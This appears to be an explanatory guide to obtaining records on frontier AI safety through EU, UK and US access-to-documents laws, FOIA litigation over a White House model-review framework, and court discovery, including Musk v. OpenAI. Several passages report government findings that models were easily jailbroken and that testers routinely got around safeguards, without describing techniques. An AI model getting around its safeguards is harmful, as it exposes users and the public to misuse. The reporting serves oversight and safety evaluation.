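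The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It publishes research on how to read the rules, such as *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which examines how a company should assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking risks. A critic could compare the paper's checklist with a published framework, but the paper is a guide to the Code, not a record of what any company filed.

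### Article 78 and access to the case file

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain. It specifically protects trade secrets, source code, investigations, national security, and criminal or administrative proceedings. The Code confirms that companies' submissions to the AI Office fall under this article.

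The article allows some disclosure, because a document may contain both confidential and harmless passages. But it requires officials to delete data they no longer need for the original purpose, subject to other laws. Daniel Ford read many of the Atomic Energy Commission's papers years after they were written. A critic of an AI company who waits that long may find that officials have deleted some of the records.

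A separate regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), governs the Commission's tests of models and its formal cases. It took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). It lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. Any outside experts it appoints must keep what they learn confidential.

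If the Commission opens a case that could lead to a fine, the regulation gives only the accused company access to the file. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the company receives the documents mentioned in them, with other people's secrets redacted. The Commission normally shows the unredacted file to a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has hired. These advisers can't show the documents to the company and may use them only for the case and related proceedings. Neither they nor the company has a right to the Commission's internal papers.

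A journalist, a safety group or the victim of an incident gets nothing under this procedure. If a business that builds on the model made the complaint that started the case, it can comment before the Commission closes the case, but it doesn't get the file either.

The regulation could still help outsiders because it lets the Commission make a company justify each confidentiality claim, supply a redacted version of each document, and briefly describe what it removed. If the company doesn't do this, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also release information over the company's objection if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. A redacted version prepared for a case would be a good document for the public to request, since the company would already have marked what it considers secret.

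### Making a request under Regulation 1049/2001

Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right of access to documents held by the Commission, including those it received from companies. The right belongs to EU citizens and to people and organizations based in the EU, but the Commission may accept requests from others. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so requests go through the Commission's online system. AsktheEU.org can also send them and publishes the correspondence, so it is a good place to look for earlier requests on the same subject.

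The applicant doesn't have to give a reason but must describe the documents precisely enough for officials to find them. As in the United States, the request must be for documents that exist. A request about the August letters might ask for:

> The standard text of the "Simple request for information" that the AI Office sent to providers of general-purpose AI models in August 2026, including the additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

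The Commission wrote these questions, so they are less likely than the answers to contain a company's secrets. Outsiders would also learn from them what kinds of documents the companies might have sent back. The applicant can request the answers separately, so that a dispute over them doesn't delay the letter's release.

The Commission has 15 working days to reply after it registers the request, and can take another 15 in exceptional cases, such as a request for a very long document. If the document came from a company, the Commission must consult the company unless it's already clear whether to release the document. The company can't veto the release. Large requests can take much longer in practice, and officials may propose narrowing them.

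The exceptions most likely to come up are these:

- Public security and international relations. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm either, and no public interest can outweigh the harm. It might use this for details of a dangerous capability or for exchanges with the US government.
- Commercial interests, including intellectual property. This would be the obvious objection to releasing a Model Report.
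- Inspections, investigations and audits. The Commission could argue that releasing companies' replies would make them less willing to cooperate.
- Unfinished decisions. The Commission may withhold internal documents if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making.

The last three exceptions do not apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

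Records of lobbying are usually easier to get than companies' technical files. In 2023 *Time* used freedom-of-information requests to obtain Commission documents about OpenAI's lobbying on the draft AI Act. The documents showed that OpenAI had asked for several amendments, some of which ended up in the legislation, according to Weatherbed. OpenAI had written these papers to persuade officials about policy. A company would probably object much more strongly to the release of its safety tests.

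### Presumptions and the public interest

The Commission normally has to explain how disclosing a particular document would cause harm. But the EU's courts let it presume harm for some categories of document without examining each one. They have accepted this for state-aid files in *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010), merger files in *Odile Jacob* (2012) and cartel files in *EnBW* (2014). One of their main reasons was that the rules for those cases already limited who could see the file, and anyone could have used a public request to get around those limits.

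The Commission could make the same argument about a formal case under the AI Act, because the 2026 regulation also restricts access. The argument would be weaker for Model Reports that companies submit routinely when they release a model. These look more like the clinical reports that drug makers send to the European Medicines Agency. In 2020, the EU's highest court refused to recognize a general presumption for those reports. The comparison is imperfect because EU medicines law has moved toward publishing such reports, while Article 78 emphasizes secrecy. The AI Office's enforcement powers are too new for the courts to have settled the point.

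An applicant who relies on the public interest needs a specific argument. The courts have repeatedly rejected general appeals to transparency, so "the public deserves to know about AI risk" would probably fail. The applicant would do better to identify a safety claim the company has made to its customers, explain why the public material can't confirm it, and name the part of the Model Report that could. The applicant should also explain why the Commission's own supervision isn't enough, because officials are likely to say they already protect the public.

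### Appealing a refusal

The first appeal is a "confirmatory application", which asks the Commission to reconsider. The applicant has 15 working days to send it, and the Commission's central secretariat handles it rather than the AI Office. The Commission then has 15 working days to reply, which it may extend by another 15. If it doesn't reply by the deadline, that counts as a refusal, and the applicant can take the next step.

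One of the two options after that is a complaint to the European Ombudsman, which is free and doesn't require a lawyer. The Ombudsman can inspect the documents and recommend their release but can't order it. Danish researchers obtained the trial reports on rimonabant this way, though it took three years.

The other option is to sue in the EU's General Court within two months. This requires a lawyer, and an applicant who loses may have to pay the Commission's costs. The court can annul the refusal but, unlike an American judge in a FOIA case, can't order the Commission to hand over the document. The Commission then has to make a new decision, which could be another refusal on different grounds. A complaint to the Ombudsman doesn't extend the two-month deadline, so an applicant who waits for the Ombudsman's answer may lose the chance to sue.

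### What the UK's AI Security Institute publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The chairs who drafted the EU's safety chapter praised its success in hiring experts from leading AI companies, but pointed out that it has no regulation to enforce. The institute can't require a company to submit a model, a safety report or an account of an incident. Before August 2026 the EU was in a similar position, and spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June.

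The Institute names the models it tested in only some of its published results. In May 2024 it reported tests on five models but called them only Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It found that all five remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but readers couldn't tell which companies' safeguards had failed. That November, the Institute and its American counterpart published a joint report on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It covered the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards, which the testers could routinely get around.

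When a report names the model tested, outsiders can compare the Institute's findings with the developer's system card. But the report is still the testers' own summary, and it may omit dangerous details for good reasons. Outsiders can't assume that the Institute has published every test it ran, or that a model passed if the Institute has published nothing about it.

The government has also published memoranda of understanding with companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. The memoranda describe broad plans for cooperation and aren't legally binding. An investigator would find the detailed terms for testing a particular model more useful: which versions the Institute could use, for how long, whether the company could comment on a draft, and who decided what to publish.

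### A freedom-of-information request in the UK

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to the department, and so to the Institute. Anyone in the world can make a written request, and the department normally has 20 working days to answer. It can take longer if it needs to weigh the public interest. It can refuse a request if finding the information would cost more than £600, which the rules treat as 24 hours of work, so a request for "everything about GPT-6 Astra" would be too broad.

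Several exemptions could apply to the Institute's records:

- Section 41 covers information that the department received from someone else in confidence. It would probably protect a developer's unpublished test results.
- Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests.
- Section 24 protects national security, while section 23 covers anything supplied by, or relating to, the intelligence agencies. These could be especially important for tests of hacking or biological weapons.
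- Section 27 protects relations with other countries, including information received in confidence from their governments. It could apply to joint tests with the United States.
- Sections 22 and 22A cover information that the department intends to publish and unfinished research that will lead to a publication.
- Sections 35 and 36 protect policymaking and frank internal discussion.

Section 23 is an absolute exemption, and section 41 is in practice absolute too, although the law of confidence has its own public-interest defense. Under the other exemptions, the department must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosing it.

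Section 41 applies only to information *obtained* from another person, so it shouldn't automatically cover results that the Institute produced itself, unless they reveal something the developer supplied in confidence. In a 2006 case about Derry's airport and Ryanair, a tribunal ruled that the agreed terms of a contract weren't normally information one side had obtained from the other. An investigator could therefore ask for the testing agreement, and expect the department to rely on commercial interests or national security rather than section 41. The department would then have to explain the likely harm or why secrecy was necessary.

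The department can sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that it has the information. This is worse for an investigator than an ordinary refusal, because the investigator can't tell whether the Institute tested the model. Asking for the number of models tested in a given year, or for the Institute's general policy on publishing results, may avoid this problem because neither request identifies a company.

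A requester who disagrees with the answer should first ask the department for an internal review, and can then complain for free to the UK's information regulator. The regulator can order the department to release the information, which the European Ombudsman can't do. Either side can appeal the regulator's decision to a tribunal. The British requester has a stronger appeal than the European one, but is asking an agency that may have received much less from the companies.

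## Requesting federal records in the United States

CAISI, the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, also depends on developers' consent to test unreleased models. The White House has had a written framework for reviewing such models since the summer of 2026 but hasn't published it. FOIA gives anyone the right to request CAISI's records and the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework in August 2026 and sued for it in September. By the end of October, the group had learned that the framework was seven pages long but hadn't received any of it.

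### What federal agencies hold

CAISI's testing agreements and evaluations would probably interest an investigator most. In August 2024 the unit, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The announcement only summarized the agreements, but the full texts should show what the government can test and whether a company can object to publication.

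The unit has published some of its results. It followed the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI could download DeepSeek's models, so it didn't need the company's permission to test them or publish the results. However, an American developer that lends CAISI an unreleased model can set conditions.

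CAISI may have published less since June 2026. Gizmodo relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. Even during a pause, the evaluations remain in CAISI's files, and a requester can ask for them and for the instruction to pause, if someone put it in writing.

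But CAISI may not have copies of everything its testers see. The National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* explains that FOIA covers a record only if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court refused access to the raw data from a federally funded diabetes study because the agency had a right to obtain the data but had never done so. If CAISI tests a model on the developer's servers and leaves the transcripts there, FOIA probably doesn't cover them, though it would cover CAISI's own notes and reports.

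President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report to the federal government on their training, security and safety test results. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to Mondaq.

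The repeal ended the reporting duty, but federal law restricts the destruction of records, so BIS should still have anything companies sent it before January 2025. A requester could ask for the blank questionnaire and the number of companies that answered. The answers would be much harder to get, because the Defense Production Act limits disclosure of information that companies submit in confidence.

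Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, and Forbes reported that the White House released the document. The Associated Press described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. A requester could seek an auditor's report only if a copy went to a federal office that FOIA covers.

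### Executive Order 14409 and the review framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had shown that they could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's summary, notes that the administration presented the order as consistent with its generally deregulatory approach. Three parts of the order matter for records requests:

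- Section 2(d) set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and the government coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. The White House launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE.
- Section 3(a) called for a classified process to test models and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
- Section 3(b) called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model. It also provided for "trusted partners", which would get the model before its general release.

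Fortune (2026) reported that the order states it doesn't create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But ten days after Trump signed it, BIS used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. A developer might reasonably wonder how voluntary the framework would be in practice.

The framework was supposed to contain the rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure for when the government gets early access to a model. The order doesn't require the government to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

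On August 3 an unnamed White House official said the framework was finished. The official added that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which quotes an Axios report. The White House went over the framework with selected companies the next day. Others had to rely on leaks, such as those in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), for an outline of it. More than two dozen organizations from the left and right later asked the White House to publish it, Semafor reported.

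### Four requests and a lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to BIS, the Treasury Department and two White House offices covered by FOIA, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for the text of the framework and the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE. It also sought records identifying each program's legal authority and the companies that had joined or that the government had invited or considered.

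The group asked for expedited processing, which moves a request ahead of others. An agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to grant it. Deana El-Mallawany, the Protect Democracy lawyer who sent the requests, gave the court an account of the replies in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026).

| Agency | Response by September 1 |
|---|---|
| ONCD | On August 17 it assigned a tracking number and said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources |
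| OSTP | On August 17 it said it couldn't accept a request sent as an attachment, so Protect Democracy pasted the text into an email on August 25 |
| BIS | None |
| Treasury | None |

OSTP's objection delayed Protect Democracy's request by 18 days, because the group's lawyers accepted that OSTP's legal deadlines ran from August 25. The lawyers treated ONCD's reply as a refusal to expedite and appealed the next day, but ONCD hadn't answered the appeal by September 1.

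The conservative group America First Legal (2026) also told a court that ONCD had refused to expedite the group's unrelated request in December 2025 and then sent nothing more. That request was number 26-F-103, and Protect Democracy's, eight months later, was 26-F-142. If ONCD numbers its requests in order, it received only about 40 in the meantime, so it can't have had much of a queue, though it may have had very few people to handle them.

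Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal district court in Washington on September 1. The ordinary 20-working-day deadline wouldn't expire until September 4 for three of them and later for OSTP. The group could sue before then because FOIA lets a court separately review an agency's refusal to expedite a request, or its failure to decide in time whether to expedite.

In a proposed order, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to require completed searches by September 15, and the records and a Vaughn index by September 30. A Vaughn index describes each withheld document and gives the exemption claimed for it. It is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), in which an appeals court recognized that requesters can't argue effectively about documents they haven't seen.

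On September 15 the parties filed a joint status report that narrowed the request to four categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Protect Democracy still wanted the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, records of the legal authority for both programs, and documents identifying the framework's trusted partners. The narrowed request no longer included lists of the AI companies taking part in either program.

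ONCD answered for all four agencies on October 30. The agencies had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused to release the records despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September. The refusal may not have broken the agreement, because a promise to search for records by a certain date doesn't normally waive the government's right to claim exemptions.

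| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI labs about trusted partners, dated June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

No court appears to have ruled on these claims yet.

### What the index reveals

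Protect Democracy posted the letter and index online, though the records themselves aren't public. Before October, outsiders had only an anonymous official's word that the framework existed. The index confirms that it does and gives its title, date and length, which makes a future request much easier to word. At seven pages, the framework can't contain very detailed rules on all the subjects the executive order assigned to it, unless it refers to other documents. A requester could ask for any appendices or agreements it mentions.

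According to the emails, the government was already telling labs by June 25 which trusted partners it had cleared to receive a covered model early, but the framework meant to govern these clearances is dated July 31. Officials were therefore making such decisions for at least five weeks before they finished the framework. They may have followed an earlier draft or decided case by case.

The index also shows that the government kept sending these messages until at least September 17, so the arrangement was in use after the framework was finished. But 28 messages could concern one model or several, and the index doesn't show how many partners the government approved or turned away.

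The government pointed only to the draft executive order for the legal authority behind both programs, and said the draft included a discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. This suggests the agencies didn't find a separate legal memo, but they may not have searched in the right place, and the Justice Department wasn't a defendant. A request to the Office of Legal Counsel would be a sensible next step, though it would probably meet the same objections.

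The index lists no record described as terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE. Perhaps companies joined without written terms, or the terms were in files that nobody searched. Protect Democracy can ask the agencies to explain their searches, and a court can order a new search if the first was inadequate.

### Exemption 1: classified information

Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified in the interest of national defense or foreign policy. The agency has to show that it followed the classification rules, most of which come from Executive Order 13526. An official's opinion that a document is sensitive isn't enough.

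The government's position looks inconsistent with the August remark about the framework being unclassified. Executive Order 14409 also expressly classifies the benchmarking process but doesn't do the same for the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out. There are several possible explanations:

- The official was wrong or was speaking loosely.
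- The framework is mostly unclassified but includes some details of the classified threshold.
- The government classified the framework after August 3.

Under Executive Order 13526, the government may classify a document after somebody requests it only if it reviews the document individually and the agency's head, deputy or designated senior official takes part in or directs the decision. Protect Democracy could ask who classified the framework and when, to learn whether the government had to follow this procedure.

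The level of classification is also unclear. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which matches none of the three levels in the executive order. Top Secret requires "exceptionally grave damage", Secret requires "serious damage", and Confidential requires "damage". The wording may just be careless drafting, but the government should have to say which level it means.

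Officials aren't supposed to send classified information over ordinary email or to people without security clearances, so if the government used an ordinary account for its emails to AI labs, it would have difficulty explaining how they were classified when it sent them. It could argue that the emails reveal more together than separately, since the classification rules sometimes allow officials to classify a compilation of harmless items.

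Courts usually defer to the government on national security, and they are unlikely to treat the anonymous remark as an official disclosure that defeats the exemption. Protect Democracy may do best to ask the judge to read the framework privately, which FOIA allows. Reading the seven pages would take only a few minutes, and the judge could then decide whether all of them need protection.

### Exemption 3: the cybersecurity law

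Exemption 3 applies when another law prohibits disclosure. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share warnings about hacking. The act's FOIA provision protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" shared with the federal government. An indicator might describe a security flaw or an attacker's methods, and a defensive measure might be a technique for blocking an attack.

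This would be a strong basis for withholding a report of an unfixed flaw that a company submitted through GOLD EAGLE, but it seems a weak one for withholding the framework. The government wrote the framework, which is supposed to set out procedures for reviewing models. The government might argue that these procedures are defensive measures, but the law protects measures that others share with the government. A list of trusted partners looks even less like a warning about a cyberattack than the framework does.

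The law's protections were due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress extended them. Their expiry wouldn't have settled the dispute, because the law continues to protect information that companies shared before that date.

### Exemption 5: internal advice

Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold internal and interagency communications that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. The October letter cites three privileges under this exemption. The deliberative-process privilege covers advice officials give before a decision, the attorney-client privilege covers legal advice, and the presidential-communications privilege covers discussions between a president and close advisers.

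The claim is strongest for the draft executive order, which is dated nine days before Trump signed the final version and apparently contains lawyers' comments. But the final order is public, so the government should explain why it can't separate the passages that became law from the lawyers' advice.

The deliberative-process privilege shouldn't cover the framework if it was final. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court distinguished advice given before a decision from statements of an agency's actual policy, which the public is entitled to read. The government might respond that it still treats the framework as a draft, even though an official told reporters it was complete.

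The presidential-communications privilege could be a bigger obstacle, because it can cover final documents. In *Center for Effective Government v. State Department* (2013), however, a district judge in the same Washington court refused to let the government use it to withhold an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the government had distributed widely among agencies. The judge objected to what she called "secret law". Other judges don't have to follow that decision, but if the classification claim fails, the facts of the framework's case would be similar.

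Exemption 5 may also not cover material that the government exchanged with AI companies. Data Privacy + Security Insider reported that ONCD sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly returned edits. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that letters from Native American tribes to the government about water rights weren't internal communications, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. The same reasoning should apply to companies editing rules they will have to follow. Protect Democracy's narrowed request didn't specifically ask for these edits, but another requester could.

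### Exemption 4 and information that companies volunteer

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from someone else. It is the exemption most likely to block requests for developers' safety tests, and it gives stronger protection to information that companies submit voluntarily.

The leading decision came from a dispute over nuclear safety. After the Three Mile Island accident, electric utilities created an organization that collected reports on problems at their reactors. It gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on the condition that the agency not release them without the organization's consent. The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of Ralph Nader's consumer movement, requested the reports.

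In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the appeals court ruled that voluntarily submitted commercial information is confidential if the company wouldn't normally release it to the public. One reason was that companies might stop supplying the information if the government published it.

The ruling left in place a stricter test for information that companies had to submit. The government could generally withhold it only by showing that disclosure would substantially harm the company's competitive position or make reliable information harder to get in future. The Supreme Court removed the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which arose from a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amounts individual stores received from food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and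 the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether information could be confidential without that promise.

A frontier developer could easily meet this legal test for most of the material it gives CAISI. It keeps its unpublished tests private, and its testing agreement may promise confidentiality. The White House framework was also supposed to include nondisclosure terms. If the government later cites those terms to withhold a developer's records, a requester will need to see the terms to check what the government promised.

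The two decisions have narrowed the legal difference between voluntary and compulsory submissions, but voluntary submission still affects what an agency has in its files. A company that submits voluntarily can bargain over what it provides or withdraw if it dislikes the agency's disclosure policy. Congress can require a company to file its test results and order the agency to publish them, as it did with the FDA's reviews of approved drugs. An agency that relies on a company's cooperation has much less freedom to require or publish such results.

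Courts have generally held that Exemption 4 doesn't cover information the government produced itself, unless releasing it would reveal a company's confidential information. This should help with requests for CAISI's own scores and conclusions. Since 2016, an agency withholding a record under an exemption such as 4 or 5 has also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm from disclosure.

The government argues that the trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists, which companies do normally keep private. But officials decided which customers to clear for early access, so the emails also record government decisions. Some partners may also have announced their access, and it would be hard to call those names confidential. The court could order the release of those names without releasing the rest of the list.

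### Smaller requests to NIST

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, wasn't a defendant in Protect Democracy's case. Its files are separate from those of BIS, so the October index doesn't show what CAISI has. A researcher could send NIST several short requests:

- NIST's log of FOIA requests that mention CAISI or the US AI Safety Institute, with the final reply to each one
- CAISI's standard testing agreement, or its agreement with one named developer
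- records sufficient to show how many models CAISI has tested before release since January 2025
- CAISI's final report on one named model that is already on sale
- any written instruction since June 2, 2026, to delay or stop publication of CAISI's evaluations

The log of past requests is a good place to begin because it shows what people asked for and whether they got it. NIST will have difficulty refusing to release a document it has already released to someone else. Requests for a total or a standard form avoid most arguments about a company's secrets.

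The final report on a model would be the most valuable record and the most likely to cause a dispute. Choosing a model with a published system card helps, because the researcher can then point to results the developer has already disclosed and ask NIST to release at least the corresponding parts of its own report.

### Wording the request

Protect Democracy tried to avoid a dispute over classified information by telling the court that it wanted only the procedures, the terms and the names of participants, not the benchmarks or the threshold for covered models. This didn't prevent the government from invoking Exemption 1, but it makes that claim easier to challenge.

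The original request bundled the framework with five other categories. A separate request for the framework might not have produced a better answer, but officials would have had no reason to delay it while they searched for emails about GOLD EAGLE. Requesters who know that a particular document exists should usually ask for it alone and send any broader request separately.

Narrowing a request can speed it up, but requesters should keep a list of what they left out. The September version of Protect Democracy's request didn't ask for the names of participating companies, so the group can't complain that the index lacks them. Anyone can file a new request for those names. It should also cover the period after September 17, the date of the last listed record.

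Protect Democracy also asked for records showing how the agencies had handled its request, including the search terms they used and the employees whose files they searched. Those records can show whether an agency failed to search an obvious place. Text messages and apps such as Signal are worth naming in a request. In November 2026 the Democratic congressman Jamie Raskin told several agencies to preserve official messages on such apps and investigate possible deletions, according to Boston 25 News' *The Latest*.

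The request should ask for a fee waiver and set a limit on what the requester will pay without further discussion. Protect Democracy set its limit at $100. The request should also ask the agency to release every part of a document that isn't exempt, which lawyers call segregability.

According to the October letter, the agencies couldn't separate any releasable information from the 60 pages. This is hard to believe of the framework, since the index gives its title and date. A court must consider segregability even if the requester doesn't raise it, but specific suggestions should help. Protect Democracy could ask for the framework's headings, its definitions, and its rules on intellectual property and nondisclosure, which are less likely than the threshold to help an attacker.

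### When expedited processing helps

A requester can get expedited processing by showing a "compelling need". Unless somebody's life or safety is threatened, the requester must be primarily engaged in informing the public, and there must be an urgent need to inform people about government activity. Journalists usually meet the first condition, but an academic or a company may not. Some agencies' rules also allow expedited processing on other grounds.

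Courts applying *Al-Fayed v. CIA* (2001) test urgency by considering whether the subject matters urgently to the public now, whether delay would harm a significant interest, and whether the request concerns federal activity. The requesters in that case wanted records on the deaths of Princess Diana and Dodi Fayed. They lost because widespread interest in the subject wasn't enough without a reason why the public needed the records soon.

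A fixed date helps a requester argue for fast processing. *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues, 2026), Protect Democracy's brief to the court, cited cases in which judges had ordered it before a census ended, during an impeachment, and before parts of the Voting Rights Act expired. Protect Democracy used the September 30 expiry of the cybersecurity law in the same way. That date was a better argument for the GOLD EAGLE records than for the framework, so the brief also argued that new models were passing through the secret review every few weeks.

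Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that the group submitted statements from other people who wanted the records, including state senator Josh Becker. According to the brief, California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal framework. A researcher seeking expedited processing should look for someone who similarly needs the records for a decision due by a known date.

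An agency may take a long time to answer a request even after agreeing to expedite it. The Justice Department agreed to expedite Freedom of the Press Foundation's request for a memo on Trump's acceptance of a jet from Qatar, then estimated that it would need 620 days, and the foundation sued.

### When to sue

If an agency misses its deadline for deciding whether to expedite a request, the requester can sue over that failure alone. Otherwise, the requester generally has to wait until the 20-working-day deadline passes before suing. If the agency refuses the request within that time, the requester must first file an internal appeal, and has at least 90 days to do so.

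The judge decides afresh whether the agency may withhold a record, and the agency must justify its refusal, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated case. That court also said it would read the exemptions narrowly. The Supreme Court took a position less favorable to requesters in *Argus Leader* when it said that courts should give the exemptions a fair reading.

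A lawsuit can be useful even before a judge rules. Protect Democracy asked for an index in its first letters, but agencies don't normally have to provide one until somebody sues. It got one 59 days after filing its complaint, a month later than it wanted but much faster than many agencies answer an ordinary request. The index let it challenge specific claims record by record.

The main drawback is the cost of a lawyer. A court can make the government pay a requester's legal fees if the requester substantially wins, or if the agency releases the records because of a lawsuit that had some merit. Researchers with little money may want to approach a press-freedom group or a university law clinic before the deadline for an internal appeal. If they file that appeal on time and lose, they generally have six years to sue. They may therefore be able to wait for a ruling on Protect Democracy's seven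 pages before paying for their own case.

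## Documents from lawsuits, share offerings and legislative inquiries

A FOIA request can produce only what a federal agency already has. Someone who sues a developer can demand documents that the company never gave to any agency, and legislators and investigators have similar powers. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its risks in writing, and it can be sued if the description is false. Lawsuits, inquiries and share offerings have all made documents about frontier developers public, but none of them was designed to show whether a model is safe.

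### How a lawsuit brings documents out

Discovery in a federal civil case lets each side demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath before trial. The material must be relevant to a claim or defense, and the effort of finding it must be proportionate to the case. A company can withhold its lawyers' confidential advice, but it can't withhold a document just because it is embarrassing.

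Outsiders see little of what the parties to a lawsuit exchange in discovery. Federal rules bar the parties from filing most of it with the court until it is used in the case. The judge usually signs a protective order, which lets each side mark documents as confidential and limits who may read them. In *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from publishing what it had learned through discovery in a case against it. In the copyright case that the *New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with the users' identities removed. The publishers' lawyers and experts can study these conversations, which remain closed to the public.

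A document becomes much easier to obtain once someone relies on it in court. In *Nixon v. Warner Communications* (1978), the Supreme Court recognized the public's general right to inspect and copy court records. In California's federal courts, a party that wants to seal a document must show "compelling reasons" if the document bears on the merits of the case, but only "good cause" if it concerns a side issue, such as a discovery dispute. Under *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006), embarrassment alone isn't a compelling reason.

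The public's claim to access is strongest for exhibits that lawyers show to a jury, but these can be hard to find afterwards. Courts often return exhibits to the lawyers when a trial ends, and some never appear in the online docket, so it helps to ask the clerk and both sides' lawyers for copies during the trial. PACER, the federal courts' online system, charges 10 cents a page for filings, up to $3 for most documents, and the free site CourtListener has copies of many of them. If a document is under seal, a journalist or researcher can ask the judge for permission to intervene in the case and argue for its release.

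### What came out in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, sued the company in federal court in 2024. He claimed that it had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning itself into a business. The case produced documents in several stages:

- In November 2024, Musk attached years of the founders' emails to his complaint. In one from 2017, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worried that Musk could end up with "unilateral absolute control" over a future superhuman AI. OpenAI published other emails to show that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company.
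- In late 2025, the transcript of Sutskever's deposition became public. He testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors before they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".
- In January 2026, the court released a large batch of exhibits, including private notes by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. These were mostly about money and control.
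- In April and May 2026, a jury in Oakland heard the witnesses.

The testimony contained the most specific evidence about safety decisions. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review models before release. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the legal department thought one new model did not need a review. She checked with Jason Kwon, a senior executive responsible for legal matters, who gave her a different account. She said no when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

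Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on preparing for more advanced AI, said Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before the same board had evaluated it. She didn't think that model was very dangerous, but she thought OpenAI needed to establish good habits before its models became more powerful.

This testimony is useful because attempts to skip a review don't normally appear in OpenAI's system cards. But it is limited to two people's recollections of events from about three years earlier, without the safety board's minutes or test results. Some of the written evidence survived partly by luck. Sutskever said he had sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak.

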